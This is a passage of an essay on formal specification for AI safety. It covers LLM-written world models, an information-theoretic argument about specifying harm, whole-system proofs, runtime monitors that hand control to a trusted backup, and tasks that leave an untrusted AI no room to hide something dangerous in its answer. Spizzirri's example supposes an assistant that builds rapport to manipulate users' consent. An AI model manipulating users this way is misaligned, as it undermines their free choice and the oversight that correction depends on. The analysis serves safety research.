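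| A grounding axiom, as text | Models in which "person" and the camera's reports differ | Readings that also change "camera" and "causes" | Words that already refer to cameras and causes |
| A working camera | Readings on which "person" concerns another building | Labelling mistakes and hidden people | Wiring, tests and people who correct mistakes |

### World models written by language models

Writing a world model by hand for every new situation is impractical, so researchers have asked language models to do it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a world model that runs correctly also describes the right situation.

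They wrote 44 scenarios: ten toy cases, nine games with known rules, 11 open-ended situations such as decisions about scarce resources, and 14 situations that depend on local customs. They used the toy cases to test their scoring method. They gave written descriptions of the other 34 to five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and asked the models to write each one as a formal game with players, states, actions and probabilities. They analysed 410 first attempts.

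Of the 135 generated versions of the games, 134 passed a strict audit for mechanical faults, such as probabilities that don't add up to 1. Only 28 of these had the same structure as the researchers' reference version. The average structural score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match. The score combines how much of the reference a generated game reproduces with how much of the generated game the reference supports.

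In the games, the usual mistake was to add things. One reference game has two levels of bid, but Claude Opus 5 added levels that the task excluded, and one of its versions had 101 states. In the open-ended situations, most of the language models left things out instead. All 135 games passed an automated checklist of required content, so the checklist did not detect the problem.

Changing a label also changed the world models that the language models wrote. When Djaffal and colleagues changed only the place named in one scenario, from India to the United States, Llama 3.3 wrote a world model with 16 states instead of eight. A safety proof that no reachable state contains an injury depends on which states the world model includes.

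A faithful world model can still score low. Several formal versions of a situation may be reasonable, and the score penalises a version that only divides the same events more finely. One hand-written version of a toy case passed every other check but scored only 0.68. The comparison also stops after three moves, and people have not yet judged whether the generated versions fit the descriptions. So the share of faithful versions is probably higher than 28 in 134. But the invented bids are clearly errors, and the mechanical audit did not detect them.

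None of these failures involves a deviant model of the kind that compactness produces. A specification that lists all the states and moves of a finite game has only one model up to isomorphism, but it can still describe the wrong situation.

### An argument from information theory

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification could ever describe harm completely. Let O be the correct answer to the question "is this harmful?" for a case chosen at random, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the answer is beforehand. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that it never removes all of it:

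I(O; I) < H(O)

Information theory gives an exact formula for the difference, in which H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the specification implies:

I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

The remaining uncertainty, H(O | I), can't be negative, so I(O; I) is never greater than H(O). It is strictly smaller exactly when H(O | I) is greater than zero. Young's proof derives this strict inequality from the assumption that harm is "external" to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. But that assumption only restates that H(O | I) is greater than zero, so the proof assumes what it sets out to show.

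Being external in the ordinary sense isn't enough. Suppose a lamp is on half the time and a sensor in the next room always reports its state correctly. The lamp is external to the sensor, but its state has an entropy of one bit, and the sensor's report supplies the whole bit.

A later paper, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025), also appeals to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it carries about its source. The theorem proves only "at most", not "less than", so the strict inequality still depends on the assumption about externality.

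Young's better argument is that people disagree about harm. When doctors have to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries, some would minimise the total harm and others the worst individual harm. If people give different answers about the same case, no description of the case can predict every answer, so the inequality is strict. But this follows from a fact about people that surveys can establish. It shows that "harm" has no single agreed meaning, not that an agreed meaning would be impossible to write down. The parties to a contract can agree on one for their own purposes.

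Young compares the limit to the halting problem. Turing's argument shows how to take any program that is supposed to solve the halting problem and construct a case that it gets wrong. But Young gives no method for constructing a harmful case that a given specification misses.

Young also proposes I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. A specification that calls every harmful act safe and every safe act harmful would score 1, the best possible, because anyone who knew the labels were swapped could work out the correct answer from its verdict. Mutual information, like truth in the permutation argument, doesn't change when we swap the labels. So even a perfect score wouldn't show that "harmful" in the specification means harmful.

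Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives a more convincing reason to doubt that a fixed text could be complete. Suppose designers require an assistant to obtain users' consent, which they understand as explicit approval. Later the assistant becomes good at building emotional rapport, and users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Until then, nobody had needed to distinguish approval from unmanipulated choice, because the two readings of "consent" agreed on every case the designers had considered, much as the ordinary and deviant readings of "+" agree on every sum anyone has worked out. This explains why the designers would probably not have written a text that covers the new cases, but it doesn't prove that no text could.

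### Leaving people out of the specification

The computer scientist Adam Chlipala, who builds systems together with machine-checked proofs that they work, would rather not put concepts like "person" at the top of a specification. His reason is that complex specifications are the greatest source of risk in formal verification, because a proof is no help if it proves the wrong theorem. The proof may also have to deal with the interaction between every two concerns in a specification, so 20 concerns produce 190 pairs. Chlipala compares human beings to a complex legacy system, because human values evolved without any pressure to make them easy to formalise.

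His alternative builds on an advantage of verifying a whole system at once. In *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, he describes a verified garage-door opener whose layers run from the application through the programming language and compiler down to the machine's instructions. If engineers verify each layer separately, they have to trust the specifications that connect it to its neighbours, and a specification of a programming language can be as long as a book. Proving one theorem about all the layers together turns those intermediate specifications into steps in the proof, so a mistake in one of them either makes the proof fail or doesn't affect the theorem. An auditor then needs to read only the assumptions at the bottom and the top specification, which is that only the holder of a certain key can open or close the door.

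Chlipala hopes that models of human beings could likewise become internal steps. An AI system might build detailed models of people because they help it achieve a more simply stated goal. A proof would show that the models serve this goal, so nobody would have to trust the models themselves.

This works well for the compiler, because the statement about the key captures what the owner wants from it. But a theorem guarantees only what its statement implies, so the garage door could meet its specification and still close on a child's hand, and the proof would not reveal the danger. To protect the child in Chlipala's way, we would need a simple statement that doesn't mention people but implies that the door won't injure them. A limit on the door's closing force comes close. Nobody has found such a statement for an AI system that gives advice or runs a company, and Chlipala accepts that people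 may not be clever enough to find one.

His argument is therefore a strong reason to keep "person" and "harm" out of a specification whenever something simpler is enough, but it gives weaker support to the claim that something simpler is always enough.

### Testing and correcting what the words apply to

Where a specification does have to mention people, the word "person" gets much of its meaning after someone has written the text. Engineers in the workshop walk past the camera in different clothes, put coats on mannequins, and retrain the software when it mislabels something. They can recognise a mistake because they already know what a person is. Their corrections, together with the wiring, make the controller's "person" respond to people.

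Ammann's programme includes plans for tools to support this kind of work. Some would help people state requirements they know only tacitly. Others would search for edge cases and hidden assumptions, or help teams revise a specification as they learn more. Another would compare incoming observations with the world model while the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues want such a monitor to hand control to a trusted backup when the observations don't match the model, because simply switching the system off can be unsafe, for example when it is driving a car in traffic.

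Monitoring is better at detecting false predictions than wrong meanings. If the camera labels a mannequin as a person and the mannequin stands where the world model predicts, the observations will fit the model, and someone will have to look at the mannequin to find the mistake.

Any finite list of corrections fits many interpretations, as Putnam could point out, but the people who made them can also correct the next mistake without first stating a rule that covers every case. A more practical weakness, shown by Spizzirri's example, is that users may approve the mistakes of an assistant that has won their trust by manipulating them. Correction works only while the people doing it can see what the system is doing and judge it independently. Spizzirri concludes that updating a specification only turns a static trap into a moving one, but this seems too pessimistic for a camera in a workshop,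 where the tailors can easily tell when the label is wrong.

### Tasks that don't need the word "harm"

Many useful tasks avoid these difficulties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could list forbidden sequences and require that the machine never start to make anything containing one of them. A sequence is a finite string written in a four-letter alphabet, and a program can compare two such strings in a limited number of steps. Deviant models can't change the result of that comparison, and nobody has to define harm to verify the program. People still have to choose the list, and engineers must ensure that the string in the machine's memory matches the molecule it produces.

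Dalrymple described a similar strategy in the interview. To protect people against an epidemic, one might verify that an automated factory makes only masks, without trying to prove that it never harms anyone. Where possible, he would also give an AI system problems with exactly one correct answer, adding arbitrary requirements to break ties if necessary. An untrusted system then cannot hide something dangerous in its choice of answer. He estimated that tasks of this kind account for 5 to 12 per cent of GDP.

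For such a task, a text with a settled interpretation is enough, and requiring a complete theory of "harm" would only introduce new mistakes. The blog post *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* treats as a straw man the idea of writing alignment properties into a specification and proving that an AI system meets it.

Because harm is so hard to specify, Young would limit a robot's speed, force and reach in hardware, just as a circuit breaker responds to the current regardless of what the software is doing. A motor that can't push with more than 150 newtons would limit the force of a blow to the tailor behind the curtain, whom the camera didn't detect, but it would do nothing about the glue fumes.
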